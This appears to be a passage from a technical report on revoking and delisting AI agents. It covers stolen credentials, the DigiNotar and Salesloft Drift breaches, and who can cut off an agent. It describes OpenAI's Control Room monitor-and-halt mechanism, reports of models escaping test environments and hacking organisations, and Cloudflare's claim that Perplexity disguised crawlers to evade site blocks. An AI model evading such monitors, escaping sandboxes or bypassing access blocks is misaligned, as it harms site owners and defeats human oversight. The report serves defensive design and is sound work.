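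Identity checks make impersonation harder but do not keep out a determined publisher. Model Context Protocol requires publishers to prove control of a GitHub account or a domain before they can use the matching name. This would have kept the postmark-mcp developer from publishing under Postmark's domain. But the developer could have published a server called "postmark-mcp" under their own GitHub name, and a banned publisher can register another account or domain. Deletion also frees a server's web address for a new entry, as contributors explained in a discussion of a code change by stationeros (2026). This helps honest publishers rename their servers, but it also means a check for duplicate addresses won't catch a malicious server that returns at the same address.

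Fees would make each attempt more expensive, and they work best with quick removal. Suppose a malicious skill earns its publisher $50 a day and stays listed for four days. A fee of $25 per skill would still leave $175 of the $200 profit. If the registry removed the skill within six hours, it would earn at most $12.50, which is less than the fee. But a $25 fee could put off hobbyists who publish useful skills for free, and a fee per account would hardly matter to an attacker who publishes 677 skills from one account.

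Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub now also checks publishers' records for signs of abuse every day and automatically warns those who exceed a threshold. It may ban them if a check after the warning's deadline gives the same result. Moderators can also hide a publisher's new skills until someone has reviewed them. The warning protects honest publishers from scanner errors, but it also gives dishonest publishers time to prepare another account.

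*Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that no marketplace ties a publication to a verified identity, so marketplaces had no way to tell the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance. Checking passports or company records would make it much harder for banned publishers to return. It would also exclude developers who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and it would not deter people who don't care about being banned. Koi reports, for example, that the developer of postmark-mcp used their real name.

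## What happened when keys and tokens were stolen

A stolen key requires a different response than a malicious listing does, because the operator is honest and wants the agent back. The operator has to shut out the thief, get a new key certified, and help others tell its own signatures from the thief's. In most of the thefts with public timelines, noticing the theft took longer than the entire response that followed.

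### Recovering from a stolen agent key

Recovery has five stages:

1. The operator notices the theft.
2. It proves to the issuer or registry that it has the right to revoke the key.
3. The issuer revokes the key's credentials and publishes the revocation.
4. The operator generates a new key and the issuer certifies it.
5. Relying parties decide which signatures made with the old key still count.

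A stolen key is hard to notice because the thief's signatures are as valid as the agent's, and copying a key changes none of the records that ANS monitors compare. An operator is more likely to notice the theft if it can compare the agent's activity log with records from the services the agent called. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a system that produces such records. Each service signs a receipt for every call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log. If the agent's log shows 20 payments and the receipts show 25, someone else may have made the other five. The owner searches for receipts by the agent's access token, so this could expose a thief who copied the token but might miss one who used a stolen key to obtain a new token. Each receipt takes the service about half a millisecond of computing, but Figuera reports that no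 service has adopted the system.

At the second stage, the thief can sign anything that the operator can sign with the stolen key. If the thief asks the issuer to revoke the key, the harm is limited because the agent is offline only until it gets a new one. The issuer should grant any revocation request signed with the key itself, since either the operator wants the key revoked or a thief has it. A request to replace the key is much more dangerous, because the thief could supply a new key that only the thief holds and lock the operator out. A registry should therefore accept an agent's key as authorization to revoke that key, but never to replace it.

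Choosing the successor needs a second authority. This could be a recovery key that the operator creates at registration and stores offline, which works well unless the operator loses it or keeps it next to the agent's key. It could also be proof that the operator controls the agent's domain, or an identity check by the issuer using company records or a known telephone number. The identity check is slow, and a persuasive thief could trick the issuer's staff.

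ANS relies mainly on control of the domain. Courtney and colleagues require a domain check for every new version, so a thief with only the agent's key can't register a replacement. But an operator can pass the check by publishing a DNS record or by placing a file on its web server. A thief who got the key by breaking into that server could probably place the file too, so after a theft a registry should accept only the DNS record.

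The draft is weaker on revocation requests, which the party hosting the agent signs with its own key. If an attacker copied that key and then wiped the server, a host without a backup could not sign the request, and the draft describes no other way to request revocation. GoDaddy's live service avoids this problem by using an account login.

### Which past signatures still count

A thief can also sign documents with a false date. A signature protects the date in a document from later changes, but whoever signs the document chooses that date. If a thief copies a purchasing agent's key on 1 March and the operator revokes it on 10 March, the thief can still sign an order on 15 March and date it 20 February. The signature is valid, and the order appears to come from before the theft.

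Sello deals with this by ignoring the signer's date. When a service's key is stolen, the registry of service keys lists it as revoked from a time $t_{\text{revoked}}$. The agent's owner then accepts a receipt signed with that key only if

$$t_{\text{log}} < t_{\text{revoked}},$$

where $t_{\text{log}}$ is the time at which the public log recorded the receipt. A thief can write any date in the receipt but can't get an honest log to record it in the past. Software makers have long used trusted timestamps in a similar way, so the idea is less new than Figuera suggests.

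The same rule would work for an agent's orders if sellers accepted only orders that appear in such a log. The table shows how the rule applies to the purchasing agent when the revocation time is set to either the day of the revocation or the day of the theft.

| Who signed | Date in the order | Date in the log | Revoked from 10 March | Revoked from 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's agent | 20 February | 20 February | Accepted | Accepted |
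| Thief | 20 February | 5 March | Accepted | Rejected |
| Operator's agent | 6 March | 6 March | Accepted | Rejected |
| Thief | 20 February | 15 March | Rejected | Rejected |

With the later revocation time, a forged order is accepted if the thief logged it before anyone noticed the theft. Figuera acknowledges this gap. Moving the revocation time back to the time of the theft closes the gap, but it also means the agent's genuine order of 6 March is rejected. The operator also often doesn't know when the theft happened. The two companies would probably have to check large orders from the nine days between theft and revocation by hand.

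Delays cause smaller errors. In Sello, a service may answer the agent and post the receipt later, so a genuine receipt from just before the revocation can reach the log too late and fail verification. Owners may also keep a copy of the key registry for up to 24 hours. During that time they could accept a forged receipt, though it would fail if they checked it again with a new copy.

ANS has a stricter rule for the keys its registration authority uses to sign events. Signatures made with such a key stay valid after the key expires, but not after it is revoked. Revoking a stolen key therefore invalidates everything the thief signed with it, but also every honest registration the authority signed with it.

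### Stolen keys further up the chain

A thief who steals an agent's key can impersonate that one agent, but a thief who steals the key of an issuer, index or log can deceive relying parties about any agent that depends on it.

| Stolen key | What the thief could forge | Who could notice | What needs replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS private certificate authority | An identity certificate for any agent | Anyone who compares the certificate with the log | The authority's root certificate in every client, and every certificate it issued |
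| ANS registration authority | Registrations and revocations | Domain owners and auditors who read the log | The key, and the signatures on honest events |
| Index, as in NANDA | Index records that send callers to the wrong address | Operators who look up their own agents, and clients that check the metadata document | The index's public key in every client, and the signature on every record |
| Transparency log | Log checkpoints, receipts and status tokens | Anyone who compares checkpoints with an independent copy | The log's key in every client, and the proofs it signed |

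A forged identity certificate would be missing from the ANS log, but it would pass the certificate check, the only check the draft requires of an agent receiving a call. Revocation doesn't help until someone discovers the forgery, because the authority can't revoke a certificate it doesn't know about.

To trace a breach of a registration authority, Courtney and colleagues rely on a label in each log entry that identifies which of the authority's machines processed it. Once auditors know which machine the attacker controlled, they can find all of its entries. But the label doesn't reveal the breach itself, so domain owners still need to watch the log for registrations they didn't request. Under the draft, the authority's machines also have no permission to change the DNS records that hold certificate fingerprints. If a domain already publishes such a record, a client that checks it would find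 that a forged server certificate doesn't match.

A stolen index key does the most damage to clients that connect using only the index record. A client that also reads the metadata document can still notice that the credentials in it are missing or belong to another agent. The thief could also show the forged record to only one victim, so the real operator would see nothing wrong when it looked up its own agent.

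In ANS, the most serious theft would be of the log's key. According to the draft, it would make every record in the log untrustworthy. The thief could show one relying party a version of the log that omits a revocation while everyone else sees the true version. In GoDaddy's software, the thief could also sign status tokens that keep a revoked agent "active" indefinitely.

Courtney and colleagues propose two defences: keeping the signing key on a different machine from the log, and regularly publishing a fingerprint of the log's whole contents to a public ledger that other organisations run. A thief with the key can sign a false history but can't change fingerprints already on the ledger. The ledger helps only if somebody compares it with what relying parties receive, and the draft's ordinary client checks don't include that comparison.

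These defences are designed for an attacker who takes over one component at a time. According to the draft, the same company may run both the registration authority and the log, and the guarantees fail if the two collude. A single break-in at such a company could have the same effect.

### DigiNotar

All major browsers trusted the certificate authority DigiNotar, and the Dutch government used it for its own websites. Attackers broke into DigiNotar's network in June 2011, and on 10 July they used its signing keys to issue themselves a certificate for Google's domains. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the attack, counted 531 fraudulent certificates.

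DigiNotar noticed the attack on 19 July and revoked the fraudulent certificates it could find, but it told neither the browser makers nor the public. It missed the Google certificate because the attackers had tampered with its records and it had no complete list of the certificates they had issued. During August, someone used that certificate to intercept Google connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran.

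A user in Iran exposed the fraud in late August after seeing a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of the certificate authorities Google used. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, and browser makers released updates over the following days that removed the company from their trusted lists. Legitimate customers, including the Dutch government, had to replace their certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

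Detecting the Google certificate took about seven weeks, by far the longest step. DigiNotar detected the wider fraud nine days after the first forged certificate was issued, but the public did not learn of it for another 41 days. An issuer has a strong motive to keep such a breach secret, since disclosure could put it out of business. Relying parties are safer if outsiders can find forged certificates without the issuer's help, for instance because clients refuse any certificate missing from a public log.

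### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift was an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and pass sales leads to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Its owner, Salesloft, held an access token for each customer's Salesforce account, and anyone with a copy of such a token could use it. In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to take data from more than 700 organisations, according to SC Media (2025).

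Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. The thieves first got into Salesloft's GitHub account, which held its code, and later into Drift's cloud systems, where they found the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives most of the dates for what followed.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
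|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion at Salesloft begins |
| 8 August | First known use of stolen tokens to take Salesforce data |
| 9 August | The thieves use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | Last known theft of Salesforce data |
| 20 August | Salesloft announces a security issue, Drift's Salesforce tokens are revoked, and Salesforce removes Drift from its marketplace |
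| 28 August | Google confirms the email theft and revokes those tokens, and Salesforce blocks Drift completely |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

For the Salesforce tokens, detection took 12 days. Decision, publication, pickup and enforcement all happened on 20 August, the day Salesloft says it detected the problem, and the public record doesn't give separate times for them. Pickup was easy because Salesforce both issues and checks the tokens, so no other relying party had to learn of the revocation. The thieves had apparently finished on 18 August. Removing Drift from the marketplace only stopped new customers from installing it, whereas revoking the tokens cut off access through existing connections.

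In its first notice, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't tell them that tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare learned on 23 August that the theft affected it (Cloudflare, 2025). Until then, it had no reason to connect the notice with its own Salesforce account or to check for stolen data.

According to Cloudflare's timeline, the thieves first logged in at 22:14 on 12 August and took some customer data the next evening. They logged in again at 11:11:23 on 17 August and had copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases by 11:15:18, less than four minutes later. A revocation that took five minutes to publish would have been too late to stop that copying, even if someone had detected the login instantly. Detecting the first login would have left four and a half days to stop the main theft.

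Restricting the tokens to known internet addresses could have stopped these logins even if nobody had noticed the theft. Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, and the thieves connected from others. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions for all outside software. An agent's token could similarly be tied to a private key, so that a copy of the token alone would be useless.

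The revocation on 20 August covered only the Salesforce connections, because Salesloft believed other customers were unaffected. The email tokens kept working until Google confirmed their misuse on 28 August, 19 days after the thieves used them. Salesloft detected nothing for the first 11 days, and the tokens kept working for another eight because it underestimated what the thieves had taken. Revoking every token Drift held and restoring the harmless ones later would have been safer.

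Salesloft couldn't revoke every credential itself. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to cancel those keys at each service. Nobody has published how long the slowest customer took, so the time it took to cut off all access is unknown.

Stolen data can also contain more credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the support cases, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. Revoking the Drift tokens did not disable these API tokens. Cloudflare replaced them in late August, more than a week after the thieves had copied them, and found no sign of misuse.

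Salesloft may also have issued new credentials too early. In its first notice, on 20 August, it told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but according to Mandiant the intrusion lasted until 5 September. Nothing published shows that the thieves took the new tokens. Still, an operator should find out how a thief got in and close that route before it asks for a new key.

### Thefts in 2026

No theft disclosed in 2026 has as clear a public timeline for an agent's credentials as Drift's. The closest case began at Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool connected to its users' Google accounts. The web hosting company Vercel (2026) explains that an attacker used the tool to take over a Vercel employee's Google account. The attacker then got into Vercel's systems and read customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and keys.

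Trend Micro (2026) dates the compromise of Context.ai to February and estimates that the attacker went unnoticed for about two months. Vercel started publishing details on 19 April. Detection was probably the longest step, but outsiders cannot measure it because Vercel gives no date for the first misuse. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects or accounts was not enough, because the stolen keys would still give access to other systems.

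Another theft involved LiteLLM, software that companies use as a gateway between their agents and AI models. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that LiteLLM's developers had placed a master key in a public code repository in May. Attackers used the key to steal three GitHub tokens and published a malicious version of LiteLLM on 21 October. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this version stole credentials and installed a backdoor, and that nobody had revoked the master key. More than 20 weeks passed between the leak and the malicious release. A 30-day expiry would have disabled the key by the end of June, although an attacker could have used it before then.

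Two hosting companies give more precise dates, though the stolen credentials didn't belong to agents. At Defang (2026), an attacker impersonated an app that the company had built for testing and given too many permissions. The attacker used the app's identity to publish a software release, and Defang's systems automatically ran the release with access to the company's main credentials. The visible activity lasted from about 06:00 to 10:30 on 12 November. Defang confirmed the theft on 23 November and announced the next day that it had replaced the credentials that gave access to customers' code and cloud accounts.

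The attack on Railway was detected much faster. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) dates the first exploit to 07:28 on 20 October and its discovery to 13:58 the same day. The attacker obtained customers' stored settings from up to about 100,000 workspaces. The company's account of the attack runs until 09:24 the next morning. If the attacker's access ended then, removing the attacker took about 19 hours after discovery, three times as long as detection. The attacker had moved through several systems, so revoking one key would not have been enough.

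More such thefts are likely because access to AI models is itself valuable. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers are collecting AI access tokens to run models at the owners' expense.

### Which step took longest

The public dates rarely separate decision, publication, pickup and enforcement, so the table combines them.

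| Case | Detection | The other four steps | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, the attack as a whole | 9 days | 41 days until the public learned of it, then browser updates | Decision and publication |
| DigiNotar, the Google certificate | About 7 weeks | A day or two, then browser updates | Detection |
| Drift, Salesforce tokens | 12 days | Less than a day | Detection |
| Drift, email tokens | 19 days | Less than a day | Detection |
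| Defang | Up to 11 days | About a day | Detection |
| Railway | 6.5 hours | About 19 hours | One of the later steps, probably enforcement |

Four incidents are too few to establish a typical cut-off time, and these four are not a random sample. A company that blocks a stolen token within two minutes has little reason to announce the theft, and thefts that nobody notices are never reported. Each timeline starts at the first known misuse, but there may have been earlier misuse. In every case except DigiNotar, one or a few companies could invalidate most of the stolen credentials themselves. Picking up and enforcing a revocation would probably take longer on an open network of agents than it did at Salesforce.

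## Who can cut off an agent, and who checks that power

Salesforce could cut off the Drift thieves within a day because it both issued the stolen tokens and checked them. On an open network, different companies do those two jobs, and others, such as domain registrars and courts, can also partly block an agent. If any of them cuts off an honest agent by mistake or under pressure, that agent loses its business.

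### What each party can stop

| Party | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's program | A thief's copy of the key, until the issuer acts |
| Host, whose servers run the agent | The agent's computing and traffic on those servers | A copy of the agent on another host |
| Model provider | The language model's answers to the operator's account | An agent that switches to another model |
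| Credential issuer | Acceptance by relying parties that check the status of its credentials | Acceptance by those that don't check, or that rely on another issuer |
| Registry | Discovery by new callers | Callers who have the address, and calls the agent makes |
| Domain registrar | Connections to the agent's domain name | Calls the agent makes with a valid certificate |
| Relying party | All its own dealings with the agent | Anyone else's dealings |
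| Maker of client software | Acceptance by everyone who runs its updated software | Acceptance by other software |
| Court or regulator | Whatever the parties within its jurisdiction can stop | Operators and servers abroad |

Only the operator, the host and the model provider can stop the agent itself. A fraudulent operator won't stop its own agent, and it can replace the host and the model provider because it chose them.

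The registrar, the company that sells and manages a domain name, can put a domain on hold, which removes the name from the domain name system. Once callers' stored copies of the agent's address expire, they can't reach it by name, whichever registry they use. This may well be an outsider's best remedy against a fraudulent agent at a look-alike domain. Since April 2024 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, has required registrars by contract to act promptly on good evidence that someone is using a domain for phishing, malware or a few other kinds of abuse. But a hold affects every agent under the domain. If a company runs 40 agents under one domain and an attacker hijacks one, the hold takes all 40 offline.

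Even a court order to a registrar may achieve little. In February 2008, a US judge ordered the registrar of wikileaks.org to disable the domain name after a Swiss bank complained about leaked documents. People could still reach the site through its numeric address and find copies elsewhere, and the judge withdrew the order two weeks later.

Makers of client software can discipline issuers as well as agents. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established certificate authority, because Entrust had broken rules for years, including by revoking certificates late. Chrome continued to trust certificates issued before a cutoff date in November, so customers had months to switch. Agent issuers face no such check yet, because no maker of agent software has a share of users close to Chrome's.

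### When delisting becomes a real cut-off

Delisting is weak because relying parties accept unregistered agents. Official advice is starting to change that. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The trade publication TechInformed, apparently describing the same document, reports that operators should keep a trusted registry and deny access to any agent or key missing from it.

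If a relying party accepts calls only from agents listed in a registry, removing an agent's entry also blocks its calls to that party once the party's copy of the registry is updated. A company can safely apply this rule to a registry of its own agents, since it bears the consequences of its own mistakes. If relying parties everywhere applied the rule to one public registry, the registry's staff could block any agent's calls everywhere by deleting its entry, and an outage that left relying parties without a usable copy would block every agent at once.

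### Stopping the model at its source

OpenAI has built a much more direct stop for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job using a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in the job and flags a problem.
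2. The monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The engine refuses, and the job can't continue.

The delay of up to 35 seconds arises in step 3 because the engine caches permissions. A relying party that caches a status list has the same problem, though the TTL here is very short. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. The system also fails closed, so if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the engine refuses all the jobs it covers until the service is back.

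The 35 seconds cover publishing, picking up and enforcing a revocation, but not detecting a problem or deciding to revoke. An agent making 10 calls a second could make 350 calls in that time, compared with 3,000 in the five minutes the ANS draft allows for a new revocation list. Neither figure includes orders or messages the agent has already handed to other services.

A public registry can't copy this design, because OpenAI controls every engine that has to refuse, while a registry doesn't control its relying parties or even know who they all are. Control Room also covers only research. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI serves its public models through a separate, more centralised system with its own means of taking a deployment offline. A model provider can block a customer whose agent misbehaves, but the customer can move to a competitor or run an open-weight model, and a thief with a stolen key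 may not need a language model at all.

### One registry with emergency powers

Speed is the best argument for a single registry that can suspend any agent. Victims would know where to report, staff could be on duty at night, and relying parties would have one list to check. The registry could require relying parties, as a condition of use, to refuse status information more than five minutes old. Its staff could see all of an attacker's registrations together, whereas an attacker banned from one of ten registries can move to the other nine. Courts and honest operators would also know whom to hold responsible.

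The main objection is that an error, a break-in or a government's demand would then affect everyone. On 28 February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru, and to help revoke the certificates of sites under them. ICANN refused on 2 March, arguing that it had to stay neutral and that it had no power to remove such domains on its own. The second reason is more useful to a designer, because a registry with a working emergency power to remove agents can't refuse a government's demand by saying it lacks that power.

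Certificate authorities did withdraw certificates from some Russian banks under sanctions that spring. Russia responded by setting up a state certificate authority. The major browsers don't trust it, so Russia told people to use browsers that do. Political revocations of agents would probably split the network in the same way, and a central registry would then lose the complete coverage that justified its powers.

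A time limit on emergency suspensions would reduce the danger. For example, a suspension could lapse after 72 hours unless a separate panel confirmed it. This wouldn't help against a government with authority over both the registry and the panel.

### Many registries and issuers

When many issuers provide credentials, as in NANDA, a mistaken or corrupt issuer can withdraw only the credentials it issued. A bank can also set stricter rules than a weather service without the two having to agree.

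How well this works depends on the rule relying parties choose. Suppose three issuers have certified the same agent, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of wrongly revoking an honest agent and a 30% chance of failing to revoke a bad one within a day.

| The relying party accepts the agent if | Honest agent wrongly refused, per year | Bad agent still accepted after a day |
|---|---|---|
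| A single chosen issuer still vouches for it | 1% | 30% |
| All three issuers vouch for it | 3% | 2.7% |
| At least two vouch for it | 0.03% | 21.6% |
| At least one vouches for it | 0.0001% | 65.7% |

Requiring two of three is better than relying on a single issuer in both columns. For large payments, requiring all three is probably better, because a wrongly refused agent can try again later, while a stolen payment may be impossible to recover.

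Most of the gains in the table depend on the three issuers being independent. If they all buy their warnings from the same scanner, they will miss the same agents and wrongly revoke the same agents. Attackers will also look for the most lenient issuer, whose approval is enough for any relying party that accepts all issuers. Most relying parties will keep the default list of issuers in their software, as browser users do with certificate authorities, so much of the power would pass to whoever writes that list.

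### Control by the owner alone

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on Ethereum, leaves removal almost entirely to the agent's owner. Its developers published the first draft in August 2025. Ethereum is a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain, and each agent is a token on it. The token's owner, or an account the owner has approved, can change the address of the file that describes the agent, and the file has a field for whether the agent is active. The owner can also transfer the token to someone else.

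Nobody else has a function to suspend or remove an agent. Clients can post feedback and later withdraw it, and independent validators can publish the results of checks. All of this stays attached to the agent, and relying parties can refuse agents with bad records.

The case for this arrangement is strongest for operators who fear the registry more than they fear each other. No company runs the registry, so there are no staff whom a competitor could persuade, or a government could pressure, to delete an entry. There is also no company whose bankruptcy would make the entry disappear.

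But a malicious owner has no reason to remove its own agent or mark it inactive. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents in the United States, including at federal agencies, in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of their intrusions. Bad feedback is a limited remedy, because an owner can abandon the token and register a new one for little more than the ledger's transaction fee.

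A stolen key is worse here than in ANS. A thief who copies the owner's private key can transfer the token, and no authority can return it. Owners can protect themselves by requiring several keys for a transfer, but they have to set this up before the theft.

Owners also have less exclusive control in practice than the design suggests. Most people will search the ledger through a website or program, and whoever runs it can hide an agent from the results. The ledger therefore depends on others to filter it, much as the MCP Registry does. The reference ERC-8004 software is also upgradeable, so someone with the upgrade key could in principle add a removal function.

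Owners should be able to retire their own agents, because they know best and nobody else is in danger. Once an agent takes other people's money, someone other than the owner must also be able to cut it off.

### The order against DigiCert

Courts can block a revocation as well as order one. On 29 July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert announced that it would revoke about 83,000 certificates within 24 hours. Its software had left out an underscore that industry rules require in one method of checking who controls a domain. The omission mattered mainly for services that let strangers create their own subdomains, but the rules set the same 24-hour deadline for any fault of this kind.

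Alegeus, a company that runs health benefit accounts, said it couldn't replace its certificates in time and sued DigiCert. On 30 July a federal court in Utah issued a temporary restraining order that barred DigiCert from revoking them. The order gave Alegeus a chance to replace the certificates but didn't decide who was right. DigiCert also gave other customers with critical systems until 3 August at the latest.

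The delay was reasonable, since an abrupt revocation could have cut patients off from their accounts and there was little sign of danger. The case is less reassuring as a precedent, because visitors to the sites would have borne the risk of a bad certificate but had no part in the proceedings. A fraudulent operator could ask for the same kind of order, and a judge with a few hours to decide might not detect the fraud.

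Short-lived credentials would change what an agent's operator has to ask a court for. If the court pauses the revocation of a one-year certificate, the certificate keeps working for up to a year. A six-day certificate soon expires by itself, so the operator would have to persuade the court to make the issuer sign new ones, which is a much bigger request than a pause.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity

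The closest thing to a public dispute over delisting an AI agent concerns Cloudflare's list of verified bots. Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, and its customers can let verified bots through while blocking others. On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity, an AI search company, from the list and added rules to block what it called Perplexity's hidden crawlers.

Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine listed and that told all bots to stay away. It then asked Perplexity's service about them and got detailed answers. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests arrived from a program posing as an ordinary Chrome browser, using internet addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It estimated this disguised traffic at three to six million requests a day across its network.

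Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of Browserbase, a company that rents out automated browsers. It said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase. It also argued that an assistant isn't a crawler when it fetches a page because a user has just asked about it, and that it should have the same access as the user. A Perplexity spokesman called Cloudflare's post a sales pitch.

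Perplexity's figures, if correct, undermine Cloudflare's estimate of the volume, but they don't explain how Perplexity's service could describe sites that had disallowed all bots. The argument about assistants is more serious and will arise with many other agents, because the rules for crawlers date from a time when almost every program that read web pages was building an index.

Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, gathered and judged the evidence, published the accusation, removed Perplexity's listing and enforced the block. No independent body examined its findings before the removal took effect. None of this makes the findings wrong. The removal ended a privilege, but it was the new rules that blocked the disguised traffic, and only at sites that used them.

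### False reports and attacks by competitors

Anyone who can get an agent removed by reporting it can use reports to harm competitors. Agent registries are too new to have good figures on this, but copyright complaints have a long history. Under US law, websites that promptly remove material after a copyright complaint are protected from some lawsuits, so they have a reason to remove it before checking whether the complaint is valid.

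*Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?* (Urban and Quilter, 2006) found that 57% of the requests in its sample to remove links from Google's index came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample drawn from over 108 million requests, most of them automated. About 4% targeted material that didn't match the work the sender claimed to own, and nearly 30% were questionable in some way. Reports about agents could be more or less reliable than these requests. A scanner can test some accusations against an agent, such as a changed file, more easily than a website can judge a copyright claim, but a business could gain a lot by getting a competitor's sales agent removed on a busy day.

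An attacker can keep an honest agent offline with false reports even if reviewers reject every one. If each report triggers an automatic suspension and a review takes six hours, four reports a day are enough, provided each is filed as the previous suspension ends. A registry can prevent this by identifying reporters, restricting those whose reports are repeatedly rejected, and refusing to suspend an agent twice on the same evidence.

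### What each safeguard costs in time

Some safeguards delay the cut-off and others only come into play afterwards.

| Safeguard | Time added before the agent is cut off |
|---|---|
| Checking the evidence | Seconds to minutes for a fingerprint comparison, often hours if a person must judge behaviour |
| A second independent reporter | On average 6 hours with three monitors like those in ANS, or 2.2 hours with ten |
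| Suspension before any revocation | None |
| Notice to the operator | None if it goes out with the suspension, the whole notice period if it comes first |
| Appeal | None if the agent is suspended meanwhile |
| Entry in a public log | About half a second if the ANS log meets its target |

The figures for a second reporter use the same assumption as the earlier estimate for ANS's quorum.

Advance notice of a suspension is the riskiest safeguard for operators and often the least useful. It gives an honest operator a few hours to respond, but a dishonest one can use that time to finish a theft. Notice at the moment of suspension helps an honest operator nearly as much, provided that it includes the evidence and someone reads the operator's reply quickly.

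Whether to suspend an agent before a full review depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let $p$ be the probability that the report is true, $H$ the harm per hour from leaving a bad agent active, and $C$ the cost per hour of suspending an honest one. If the review takes $r$ hours, waiting has an expected cost of $pHr$ and suspending at once has an expected cost of $(1-p)Cr$. Suspension is better if

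$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

Suppose a bad agent would steal $1,000 an hour if left running, and an honest one would lose $200 an hour in sales if suspended. Suspending an agent during a review then reduces expected losses if the chance that it is bad is above 200/1,200, or about 17%. The length of the review doesn't change this threshold, because both losses grow in proportion to it. A warning from a scanner that is right a quarter of the time, as with the ClawHub skills, would justify a suspension. If the agent books hospital transport and a suspension costs $5,000 an hour, the threshold rises to 83%, and one such warning is far from enough.

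A second reporter can close that gap. Suppose it would flag 80% of bad agents and only 5% of honest ones. Its confirmation would multiply the odds that the agent is bad by 16, from 1:3 to 16:3, which is a probability of 84%. That calculation fails if one competitor controls both reporters. The formula also treats $p$ as fixed, but a registry that suspends agents automatically will attract more false reports, which will lower $p$.

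Slow appeals can do more damage than hasty suspensions. Under US copyright rules, a website restores material 10 to 14 business days after the user objects, unless the complainant goes to court. An honest agent that loses $200 an hour while suspended would lose about $67,000 in two weeks, but $1,200 if the review took six hours. If a registry can suspend agents at any hour, it should also have someone on duty who can restore them.

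Public logs let outsiders see whether a registry treats its own customers, or a government's critics, differently from everyone else. The logs need to include the reason for each removal and who requested it, because outsiders can learn very little from the word "revoked" alone. They should also record when a suspension turns out to be mistaken. Otherwise, automated relying parties may keep penalising an agent for an accusation that failed.

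### What the US agencies ask for

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, the US government's most detailed advice so far on agents that act without instructions. It contains ten practices for preparing for, detecting, stopping, recovering from and reporting incidents involving such agents. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the advice followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

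The practices are voluntary. They are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The intended audience doesn't include credential issuers or registries.

An event counts as a "control incident" only if an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. In a footnote, the agencies class actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, so they don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition therefore excludes a hijacked freight-booking agent and a fraudulent agent that does what its operator wants. The guidance is mainly about agents that do something nobody asked for, even though their keys are safe, their operator is honest and there is no attacker. The operator usually has both the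 means and the motive to stop such an agent, so it makes sense that the agencies address the operator.

They want these organisations to build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". They also ask for a written policy for responding to particular scenarios, systems that can enforce it automatically, practice drills, and a channel for outsiders to report incidents. This channel could considerably speed up detection, because the victim of a misbehaving agent often notices the problem before its operator does.

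Johnson adds that the guidance calls for company shutdown policies and for senior executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. It also warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain an agent. Human judgement is valuable here, but waiting for an executive who is asleep can add hours to the decision step. Automatic enforcement could stop the agent first and let the executive decide later whether it may start again.

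An outside company that an agent is attacking can complain through a set channel but cannot make anyone act. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises NIST's guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. For now, a victim's most dependable option is to refuse the agent directly.

### Whether any law requires revocation or delisting

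Some of the parties have binding duties, but these come from laws that were not written for agent registries.

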